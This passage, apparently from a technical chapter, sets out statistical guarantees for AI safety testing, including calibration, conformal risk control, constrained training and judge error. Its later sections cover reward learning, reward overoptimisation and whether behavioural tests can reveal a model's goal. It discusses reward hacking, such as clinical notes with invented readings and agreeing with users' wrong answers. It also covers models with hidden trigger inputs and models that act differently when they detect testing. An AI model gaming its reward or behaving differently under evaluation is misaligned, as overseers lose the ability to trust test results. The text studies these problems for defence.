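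probability of breaking the rule on a fresh email ≤ share of test replies that broke it + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

If 50 of 10,000 test replies break the rule, the upper limit on the true rate of rule-breaking is 1.7% at 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation lowers it to about 0.63%.

The designers must write the rule before the test, for the same reason that a hypothesis class must be chosen before anyone sees the data. If they write 20 rules beforehand, the union bound raises the margin only from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

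The bound also concerns an average. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad reply, or that one email in 1,000 always gets one. In the first case, an attacker who sends the same email 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad reply. In the second, an attacker who finds such an email succeeds every time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore estimates failure probabilities over repeated responses. A language model labels each response, and each label counts as a failure or not, which is a 0-or-1 loss.

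### Groups and multicalibration

The average rate can be low even when the rate in one group is high. We can bound each group's rate by treating its examples as a separate sample. With 100 test emails from a group, the two-sided margin is 14 points for that group alone and 20 points if the bound must hold for 100 such groups at once. The largest margin depends much less on the number of groups than on the size of the smallest group.

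Many systems also give a probability with each answer, such as a 75% chance that it is correct. These probabilities are *calibrated* if 75% of the answers given a 75% chance are correct, and likewise for every other probability. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a score could be calibrated overall but overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals, because the errors cancel.

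*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed *multicalibration*, which requires approximate calibration within every group in a chosen collection of possibly overlapping groups. The motivation was fairness. If a bank assigns everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average as their estimated chance of repaying a loan, its estimates are calibrated for that community, but it turns away the members who would have repaid. Multicalibration protects those members if some group in the collection distinguishes them from the rest of the community. It can't cover every possible group, because that would require a correct probability for each individual.

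The usual algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value where the prediction differs from the observed rate, replaces the prediction with that rate, and repeats. If a correction affects 2% of cases and moves the prediction by 25 points, it lowers the average squared error by 0.02 × 0.25² = 0.00125. Squared error starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most 800 corrections of that size. Each correction depends on earlier ones, which creates the problem of adaptive reuse. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use tools from differential privacy to show that the result still holds on new data.

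*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example of errors that cancel within a topic. The paper's predictor, already calibrated by topic, estimated the probability that answers by Qwen3-8B, an open language model, were correct. For computer-security answers with predictions between 70% and 80%, the average prediction was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the rest. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered squared error by 4.5–15.0% on four question sets, compared with calibrating by topic alone.

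Multicalibration needs more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that achieving multicalibration error ε takes about 1/ε³ examples in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, while ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε². Reducing the error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. Ordinary calibration is easier because a predictor that always gives the overall average is calibrated. The number of groups adds only a logarithmic factor. With a fixed number of groups, 1/ε² is enough as ε shrinks, because one can estimate the average separately for every combination of group memberships, although 20 groups can have about a million combinations.

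### Choosing a threshold on calibration data

Now suppose a classifier gives each of the assistant's drafts a risk score, and the system withholds drafts that score above a threshold. The loss is 1 if a draft that breaks the rule goes out. The designers want this to happen for at most 1% of drafts, and they have 999 drafts that people have checked.

*Conformal risk control*, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extends conformal prediction to this kind of problem. The rule here is to choose the most lenient threshold that lets through at most 9 bad drafts among the 999. In general, for losses between 0 and 1, it picks the most lenient setting for which

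(total loss on the n calibration examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. The proof adds the next draft to the 999:

1. Consider the most lenient threshold that lets through at most 10 bad drafts among all 1,000. The chosen threshold is at least as strict, because the next draft can add at most one to the count of 9.
2. A stricter threshold never lets through more bad drafts, so the chosen threshold's loss on the next draft is no higher.
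3. The threshold in step 1 doesn't depend on the order of the drafts. If the drafts are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss is at most 10/1,000.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this expectation is over the calibration data as well as the next example, so a particular threshold can have a risk above α. In an experiment on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of the pixels that showed polyps. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of splits exceeded 10%, though some of the variation came from having only 781 test images.

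Step 2 fails if a stricter setting can raise the loss, for example because the loss also counts harmless drafts that the system withholds. For some such losses, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, and that the condition in step 2 is only one way to obtain it. The method could therefore be extended by obtaining stability in other ways. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) needs such an extension because its adjustable setting determines which actions a policy takes, so changing the setting may raise or lower the expected loss.

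*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) does not need the condition, and it controls the probability of choosing a bad threshold. It starts with a list of N thresholds fixed in advance. For each one, it tests the hypothesis that the threshold's risk is above α, and it keeps the threshold if it rejects that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold it keeps has a risk of at most α. The designers can then choose any of these thresholds, even by looking at the same data again, but the method may not keep any.

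With 10,000 checked drafts, α = 5% and δ = 0.05, a single threshold passes a test based on Hoeffding's inequality if its measured risk is at most 3.8%. Dividing δ equally among 100 thresholds lowers this limit to 3.1%. *Fixed-sequence testing* keeps the limit at 3.8% by testing each threshold at the full δ, in an order chosen beforehand, typically from strict to lenient, and stopping at the first failure. It can keep a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

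### Training under a constraint

These methods adjust a finished model. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, put a similar requirement on the training algorithm. Users define a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where values above zero are unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

P( g(trained model) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Such algorithms are called *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, and the framework was published in *Science* in 2019. A common design trains a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. The algorithm returns the candidate if the upper confidence limit on g is at most zero, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

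Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a standard algorithm often returned policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, so by the rule of three its failure rate in that simulation is at most 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

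Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied this design to three language models with about 1.5 to 3 billion weights in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They used human comparisons of responses to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then trained each language model to maximise helpfulness under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, and returned it only if it passed a final test on held-out prompts. They report that the method produced safe models with high probability. But "safe" in the guarantee means a low average score from the trained harm model, which can be wrong.

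The guarantee also covers only one run. If a developer trains 20 models that all violate the constraint and tests each on fresh data with δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't give machines human values or prevent behaviour that the user never considered. A constraint can still catch a wrong goal that someone has thought of. For example, if the email assistant may block at most 1% of wanted mail from strangers, and the test includes enough such mail, the assistant that blocks all strangers will fail. But if most of the wanted mail in the test consists of job offers, an assistant that lets through anything resembling a job offer might pass. Its measured rate can be the same as that of an assistant with the intended goal, because the rate only describes what each assistant does on the test distribution.

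### Perturbed inputs

An attacker may get an email past a filter by rewording it slightly. The *robust risk* is the probability that the filter misclassifies at least one allowed rewording of a fresh email. It takes the worst case over rewordings but still averages over emails. For a fixed filter, Hoeffding's inequality applies as before, provided testers can find the worst rewording of each email. If they try only some rewordings, they may underestimate the risk.

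Learning a robust filter is harder. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that a class with a VC dimension of 1 can have robust losses of arbitrarily high VC dimension. An example uses m emails with no rewordings in common. For each subset, the class contains a filter that misclassifies one rewording of every email in the subset and classifies everything else correctly. No two filters share a mistake, so no pair of inputs can receive all four labellings, and the VC dimension is at most 1. But each filter makes a robust error on exactly the emails in its subset, so the robust losses shatter all m emails.

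They build on this to construct a class that no *proper* learner (one that must return a member of the class) can learn robustly, even when some filter in the class has zero robust risk. For any proper learner and sample size, there is a distribution on which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

An *improper* learner, which may return a model outside the class, can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension. The method takes a majority vote of several filters from the class. In the example with m emails, any three different filters make their mistakes in different places, so their majority vote makes no mistakes. The sample size in the theorem can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, but for half-spaces it grows roughly as its square.

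### Errors by the grader

These guarantees cover only the loss that the grader assigns, as with the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. If the grader is wrong on a fraction e of cases, the measured rate of rule-breaking equals the true rate plus the rate of false alarms minus the rate of misses. These two error rates add up to e, so the measured rate can be off by up to e even with unlimited data. For example, if a judge finds no violations in 10,000 replies, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the measured rate. If that judge errs on 2% of cases, the true rate could be as high as 2.03%.

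*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared methods for detecting unsafe responses. A program that searched for telltale phrases labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. On 185 responses, a language-model judge's labels agreed closely with a human's (Cohen's κ = 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

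Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The accuracy it reports is, on average,

0.9 × true accuracy + 0.3 × (1 − true accuracy) = 0.3 + 0.6 × true accuracy.

A model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60%, and one with 95% scores 87%. Subtracting 0.3 from the score and dividing by 0.6 recovers the true accuracy, like the earlier calculation of the share of spam from the share of flagged mail. People have to label some answers to estimate the judge's two error rates. If the judge's score is 50%, it takes about 900 labels, half of them on correct answers, to get a 95% interval for the true accuracy that is ten points wide, even with unlimited judged answers.

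The judge's error rates can also differ between models. Suppose two models are equally accurate at 50%, but the judge accepts 30% of one model's wrong answers and 34% of the other's. The second model appears two points better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using the same correction for several models without justification, and warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models.

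### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give another way to combine a cheap judge with a small human-labelled sample. The estimate is

judge's average on the large sample − average of (judge − human) on the small sample.

The second term estimates the judge's bias. Suppose the judge flags 24% of 100,000 replies. People then label a separate random sample of 1,000 replies, on which the judge raises 45 false alarms and misses 15 violations. Its rate is therefore 3 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 21%. The 95% margin is

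1.96 × √( 0.0591/1,000 + 0.1824/100,000 ) ≈ 1.5 points,

where 0.0591 is the variance of the judge's errors and 0.1824 the variance of its verdicts. The 1,000 human labels alone would give a margin of 2.5 points, and it would take about 2,700 to match the combined method.

The method helps only if the judge's errors vary less than the human labels do. If 2% of replies break the rule and the judge errs on 6%, the corrected interval is about 1.7 times as wide as one from the human labels alone. This case matters for safety tests because serious violations are often rare. *PPI++* (2023) deals with it by using the data to choose how much weight to give the judge. The intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which can fail when the human sample contains only a few violations.

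Prediction-powered inference in this form also requires both samples to come from the same distribution. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when they don't, while their own correction remains valid if the judge's two error rates stay the same. Both methods treat the human label as the truth, so if a reply reveals a secret too indirectly for the labellers to notice, neither will count it as a violation.

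## Reward functions learned from data

Nobody can write down a formula for a good email reply, so developers often learn a scoring rule from data and train a system to maximise the score. This rule, called a *reward function*, gives each response or outcome a number, and higher is better. The system being trained is a *policy*, a rule that chooses responses or actions. Its *regret* is the true reward lost by using it instead of the best available policy.

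A learned reward function is an objective that people can test on examples, unlike a goal that was never written as a reward function. Learning theory can therefore bound the reward function's errors, but a small average error doesn't always lead to low regret.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations, such as a record of how an experienced secretary handled each email. It requires an assumption about how the secretary's actions depend on the reward. The simplest is that the secretary always takes the best action. A common alternative is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so the secretary sometimes makes mistakes but rarely serious ones.

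Developers of language models mostly use comparisons. People often find it easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. The standard assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r is the reward function, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. Training fits r to maximise the probability of the recorded preferences. The resulting *reward model* is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training a policy on such a reward is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

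### What held-out preference accuracy measures

The obvious way to test a reward model is on comparisons that were not used to train it. Its held-out preference accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it gives the preferred reply the higher reward. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% margin of error with 10,000 independent pairs is 1.4 percentage points.

The best possible score is usually below 100%, because people's choices are noisy. If the true rewards differed by 1 in every pair, even the true reward function would agree with the labels only 73% of the time. The score also does not depend on the size of the differences, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves it unchanged.

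Most importantly, the score is an average over the pairs of replies that the labellers compared, and existing models usually wrote those replies. Training a policy on the reward changes which replies it writes, so the training itself causes a distribution shift. This shift favours replies with high learned rewards, including those whose rewards are too high by mistake.

### Reward functions that fit the same data

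Some errors would remain even with unlimited data. Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to one prompt changes none of the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so comparisons between those replies can't reveal the change. This doesn't matter for choosing a reply, because the best reply stays the same.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalised this reasoning by grouping together all reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. The ambiguity within a group is harmless for a given purpose if every function in the group gives the same result, such as the same best policy.

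Their tasks have many steps. Each action leads to a new state with some probability, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, where γ is below 1. Two ways of changing a reward function are especially important here:

- *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. When we add up the discounted rewards, these terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state). Every course of action from that start changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment.
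- *Redistribution* raises the reward for one possible result of an action and lowers it for another, keeping the action's expected reward the same.

The table gives some of the results for unlimited data, assuming that the analyst knows how noisy the choices are:

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A policy that uses all the best actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
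| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of any parts of episodes | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any parts of episodes | Rewards for impossible steps; the scale of the rewards, and in some environments more |

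We can learn more from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A's reward is about 1 higher than B's. If they always prefer A, we learn only that A's reward is higher, not by how much.

Knowing the order in which a user ranks outcomes is not enough to choose between options when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a user would rather receive a job offer promptly than late, and late rather than never. One filter delivers 90% of offers promptly and loses the rest, while another delivers them all late. With rewards of 10 for prompt, 5 for late and 0 for never, the first filter is better, with an expected reward of 9 compared with 5. If the reward for late delivery is 9.5, the second filter is better, even though the user's ranking is the same.

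For most of the other kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues study, the ambiguity is harmless if the policy runs in the same environment the data came from.

### When the environment changes

Suppose the email assistant can click an "unsubscribe" link or leave it alone, and leaving it alone has a reward of 0. Most links work, but some are traps that confirm the address to a spammer. Here are two reward functions for clicking:

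| | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | 1 | 0 |
| The link is a trap | −4 | 5 |
| Expected reward if 10% are traps | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward if 50% are traps | −1.5 | 2.5 |

When 10% of links are traps, both functions give the same expected reward for every action. A secretary would act the same way under either function, including making the same mistakes, so no number of demonstrations could distinguish the two functions. An assistant trained on either would click, which is the right choice. If spammers then turn half of the links into traps, the assistant with the alternative reward function keeps clicking, because that function favours traps.

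Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. If the data don't rule out redistribution and the probabilities of an action's possible results change even slightly, then for any expected reward we choose, some reward function that fits the data gives the action that expected reward. But the function may need extreme values. If traps rise only from 10% to 11%, an expected reward of 100 for clicking requires a reward of about −995 for a working link and 8,956 for a trap. If we knew that all rewards lay between −5 and 5, that increase in traps could change the expected reward by at most 0.1. The theorem also requires rewards that depend on an action's result, because rewards that depend only on the state and the action can't be redistributed.

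Other data can remove the ambiguity. People who compare the two results will prefer the working link, which rules out the alternative reward. Demonstrations from a mailbox where half of the links are traps will also rule it out. More generally, Skalse and colleagues show that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, unless one already settles everything the other does.

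No such remedy exists for situations missing from all of the data, such as the job offers from strangers in the earlier example. The reward learned for these situations depends on the learning algorithm.

These results also assume that the model of human choice is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people differ from the standard models, for example in how they treat risk and delay. They also cite earlier experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward. Learning the model of choice from the same behaviour doesn't solve this in general, because someone who always takes the best action under a reward function r acts exactly like someone who always takes the worst action under −r.

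### From reward error to regret

Now suppose that the learned reward r̂ is close to the true reward r on the available data. Let ε be the average size of the error, |r̂ − r|, under the data distribution. Write r(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and r̂(π) for its average learned reward. If π* is the best policy under r and π̂ the best under r̂, the regret of π̂ is

r(π*) − r(π̂) = [r(π*) − r̂(π*)] + [r̂(π*) − r̂(π̂)] + [r̂(π̂) − r(π̂)].

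The middle bracket is at most zero, because π̂ maximises r̂. The first bracket is at most the average error on the replies that π* gives, and the last is at most the average error on those that π̂ gives. Let C* and Ĉ be the largest density ratios of the two policies, meaning the most that either policy multiplies the probability of any reply compared with the data. By the change-of-measure bound, the two average errors are at most C*·ε and Ĉ·ε. Hence

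regret ≤ ε · (C* + Ĉ).

With ε = 0.01, C* = 5 and Ĉ = 20, the regret is at most 0.25. C* is moderate if the data include plenty of good replies. Ĉ is harder to control because it depends on the learned reward, and optimisation can greatly increase the probability of the replies that r̂ overrates.

### A rare error that optimisation finds

*Best-of-n sampling*, a simple way to optimise a reward, draws n replies from a model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. No reply can become more than n times as likely as it was under the model, so Ĉ is at most n. The same limit applies to a selector that picks from the same n replies by their true reward. Regret relative to that selector is at most 2nε, a bound that grows with the amount of optimisation.

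Suppose one reply in 1,000 is worthless, but the reward model gives it the top reward, 1. The other replies have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the model scores them perfectly, so ε is only 0.001. The model's errors affect at most 0.2% of pairs, far less than the 1.4-point margin of error in a preference test with 10,000 pairs.

The probability that at least one of n replies is an overrated one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and whenever one is present, the system returns it. The average rewards are:

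| Replies drawn (n) | Chance of returning a worthless reply | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The true reward peaks at about n = 31 and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. At n = 1,000, the system does worse than the model does without selection.

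In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against a learned reward, using a separate reward model in place of human judgement to measure the true reward. As they optimised harder, the true reward first rose and then fell, a pattern called *reward overoptimisation*.

### Pessimism and penalties

One remedy is to distrust high rewards estimated from little data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses this approach for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to n comparisons estimates the weights with error of order √(d/n), but only for combinations of features that the comparisons cover well.

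A fitted reward function can overrate a reply that appears in only one comparison. If the reply's true reward is 1 lower than its rival's, it still wins 27% of the time. After such a win, the reward function that best fits the data gives it the highest reward the model allows. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a problem with only four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

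Their *pessimistic* method keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons. It scores each policy by its lowest average reward under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest such score. With high probability the true weights are in the set, so a policy's pessimistic score is no higher than its true reward. It follows that

regret ≤ r(π*) − (pessimistic score of π̂) ≤ r(π*) − (pessimistic score of π*).

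The last expression involves only the best policy, so Ĉ no longer appears. An overrated reply can be selected only if its pessimistic score is also high. The bound is of order √(d/n), multiplied by a term for how well the data cover the best policy. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, but that constant can be large because it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

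The method can't be run directly on a neural network. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao regard the usual penalty in human-feedback training as a substitute for it. Training with this penalty maximises

average learned reward − τ · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the original model and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from it. The best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r̂/τ). If rewards lie between 0 and R, no reply becomes more than exp(R/τ) times as likely.

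In the example with worthless replies, τ = 0.1 raises their share from 0.1% to only 2.4%, and the average true reward is 0.78. With τ = 0.02, worthless replies make up 87% of the output and the average true reward falls to 0.11. A penalty therefore limits the damage only if it is strong enough for the errors in the reward, and developers rarely know how large those errors are. If rewards have no upper limit, exp(R/τ) gives no bound. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that the penalty can fail when very large errors in the reward are too common.

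The penalty also links a policy's value to its coverage. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy whose penalised reward is close to the maximum must give reasonable probability to the optimal policy's replies. Without a penalty, two policies can be almost equally good and never give the same reply. For rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty strength of τ = 1 and a shortfall of 0.1 from the maximum, the theorem caps the average density ratio of the optimal policy to the other policy at 1.9. With τ = 0.1, the cap is about 485 million, so the result is useful only when the penalty is strong.

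More data can't fix a reward model of the wrong form. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) considers a true reward that is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. The bound for training through a reward model then contains an extra error that stays constant as the number of comparisons grows. The paper also covers *direct preference optimisation*, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In that analysis, a suitable choice of τ can make the corresponding error shrink with more data, though the result still assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

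### Transfer to new prompts

A policy trained on a limited set of prompts may also do worse on others. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) bound this effect in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* using uniform stability, with prompts as the training examples. They show that replacing one of n prompts has little effect on the penalised reward that the trained policy earns on any prompt. The trained policy then falls short of the best policy by an amount of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of features.

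The bound covers a policy at an exact stationary point of the training objective, where the slope is zero. With n prompts, gradient ascent needs about n² steps to reach a bound of the same order, and stochastic gradient ascent needs about n⁴. For 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps. More training improves stability here, whereas the bound of Hardt and colleagues for non-convex losses gets worse with more steps. The difference comes from the special form that Li and colleagues assume for the reward and policy.

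They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the training algorithm can look it up for any prompt and reply. The features that appear in training must also cover those of all other prompts and replies, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. They tested the predicted rates only in simulations, with 24 and 32 features.

The theorem therefore concerns transfer to new prompts, not the recovery of human preferences. If a faulty learned reward of the same form replaced the true reward in the proof, the conclusion would hold for the faulty reward. A policy that exploits an error on the training prompts would then earn almost as much undeserved reward on new ones. Li and colleagues warn that ignoring a mismatch between the assumed and real preferences could lead people to underestimate alignment errors in safety-critical uses.

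### Labelling where optimisation will go

Another remedy is to correct the reward on the outputs that optimisation is likely to favour. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied a developer who has a cheap automated judge and can afford expert labels for a small number of outputs. The developer uses those labels to correct the judge and then trains the model on the corrected version. With the penalised objective above, they prove that

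regret ≤ (1/2τ) · C · V.

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error on the distribution that the labelled outputs came from. C is the largest density ratio relative to that distribution among the final model, the ideal model and the models between them. The bound has the same structure as ε·(C* + Ĉ), but here the developer can choose the distribution.

Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both the true reward and the corrected judge are within a stated distance of the original judge. For each output, they find the highest probability that training on any reward within that distance could give it. Scaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives the *envelope*, the distribution with the smallest worst-case C. One can sample from it by drawing outputs from a model trained on the original judge and keeping the less probable ones more often. They acknowledge that developers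 typically can't verify the assumption about distance.

The advantage is largest for rare errors. Suppose the judge overrates K bad outputs, with a total probability of 1 in 1,000, and labelling one corrects the judge only on that output. Finding them all takes on the order of K·log K labels if outputs are sampled from the envelope, and about 1,000 times as many if they are sampled from the original model. No other distribution does substantially better.

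In one experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, including records of vital signs such as blood pressure, and so overrated notes with invented readings. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The table compares the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs:

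| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The judge's completeness score rose with training in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference. The envelope's main effect was to prevent harm, since quality was only 0.007 higher than before training. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored quality and labelled invented findings because physicians could not review thousands of notes. The experiment therefore shows better agreement with that model, which may miss some of the same problems as the judge.

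A second experiment used trivia questions with known answers. A user stated a wrong answer, and the model could either agree or give the correct one. The model was initially wrong on 3.1% of the questions. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, so optimising for its score raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and few of the labels showed how the judge scored wrong ones. With 256 labels from the envelope, half of them on wrong answers, the error rate dropped to 2.1%. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimised policy exactly from the model's probabilities for the two answers, so this result isolates the effect of label choice from other difficulties of training.

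## Whether behaviour can identify a learned goal

Most trained policies contain no explicit reward function, but people still attribute goals to them, such as keeping out strangers. Whether a test can show that a policy's goal is the intended one depends partly on what "goal" means.

### Two meanings of "goal"

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguish a system's *behavioural objective* from a *mesa-objective*. The behavioural objective is the one the system's behaviour appears to optimise or, more formally, the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. A mesa-objective exists only if the trained network itself runs a search, for example over possible plans. It is the criterion, represented inside the network, that the search uses to score the options.

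A bottle cap has no mesa-objective, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. It does have a trivial behavioural objective, which assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else. Every system maximises some reward like this, so a behavioural goal is informative only if it is much simpler than a list of the system's actions and predicts what the system will do in new situations.

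"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, two goals that agree in training, like "keep out unwanted mail" and "keep out strangers".

If a goal is a summary of behaviour, two systems that act alike everywhere have the same goal by definition, and verifying the goal means showing that the policy acts as the intended goal recommends in every situation it may meet. If a goal is an internal structure, behaviour is only indirect evidence of it, so verifying the goal means finding the criterion inside the network, checking that it matches the intended goal and showing that it controls the actions.

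Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he prefers the internal definition because it supports arguments about how likely training is to produce such a model. The definition's disadvantage is that a network may have no explicit criterion to find. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. An assistant that blocks all strangers loses the job offers whether or not it runs a search.

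### Goals that agree on every test

Suppose two policies have different goals but give the same responses, with the same probabilities, to every input that the test distribution D can produce. If testers draw n inputs from D and record the responses, any given record is as probable under one policy as under the other. The verdict depends only on the record, so both policies pass with the same probability. A test that fails the policy with the wrong goal 99% of the time therefore fails the one with the right goal just as often.

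This holds for any number of tests and any method of analysis. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier argument about two worlds with the same data, but applied to policies.

Now suppose the policies respond differently on a fraction p of test inputs. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the probability that independent tests all miss these inputs is at most δ if their number is

n = ln(1/δ) / p.

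For p = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 30,000 tests. If wanted emails from strangers make up one email in 100,000, the number rises to about 300,000. The testers must still recognise which response is wrong.

### Two formal versions from 2026

Two preprints, each by a single author, develop this argument for safety tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on a set of trigger inputs. These inputs make up a fraction p of the test distribution and a larger fraction q of the inputs in use. The unsafe model's average loss on them differs by L from its loss elsewhere. After n random tests, any method of estimating the average loss in use has an expected error of at least

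(qL/4) · (1 − p)ⁿ

for at least one of the two models.

If p = 0.0001, q = 0.5, L = 1 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905 ≈ 0.11. A more direct argument gives a bound twice as large. With probability 0.905, no test uses a trigger input, and the estimate has to be the same for both models. But their true average losses differ by 0.5, so the errors for the two models average at least 0.25. The expected error for at least one of the models is therefore at least 0.25 × 0.905 ≈ 0.23. Always guessing the midpoint, without any tests, would give an error of 0.25.

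Much of the difficulty comes from the assumptions in the set-up. Trigger inputs are 5,000 times as common in use as in the tests, and the unsafe model shows no sign of a problem on any other input. Srivastava says that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. The lower bound also falls to 0.006 at 30,000 tests, so it doesn't rule out that large random tests could work.

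Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, focuses on evaluation awareness. The theorem has three assumptions:

- testers observe behaviour in only a finite set of interactions;
- policies may depend on signals correlated with being tested;
- two hypotheses about the model's alignment predict the same behaviour throughout the tested interactions but different behaviour elsewhere.

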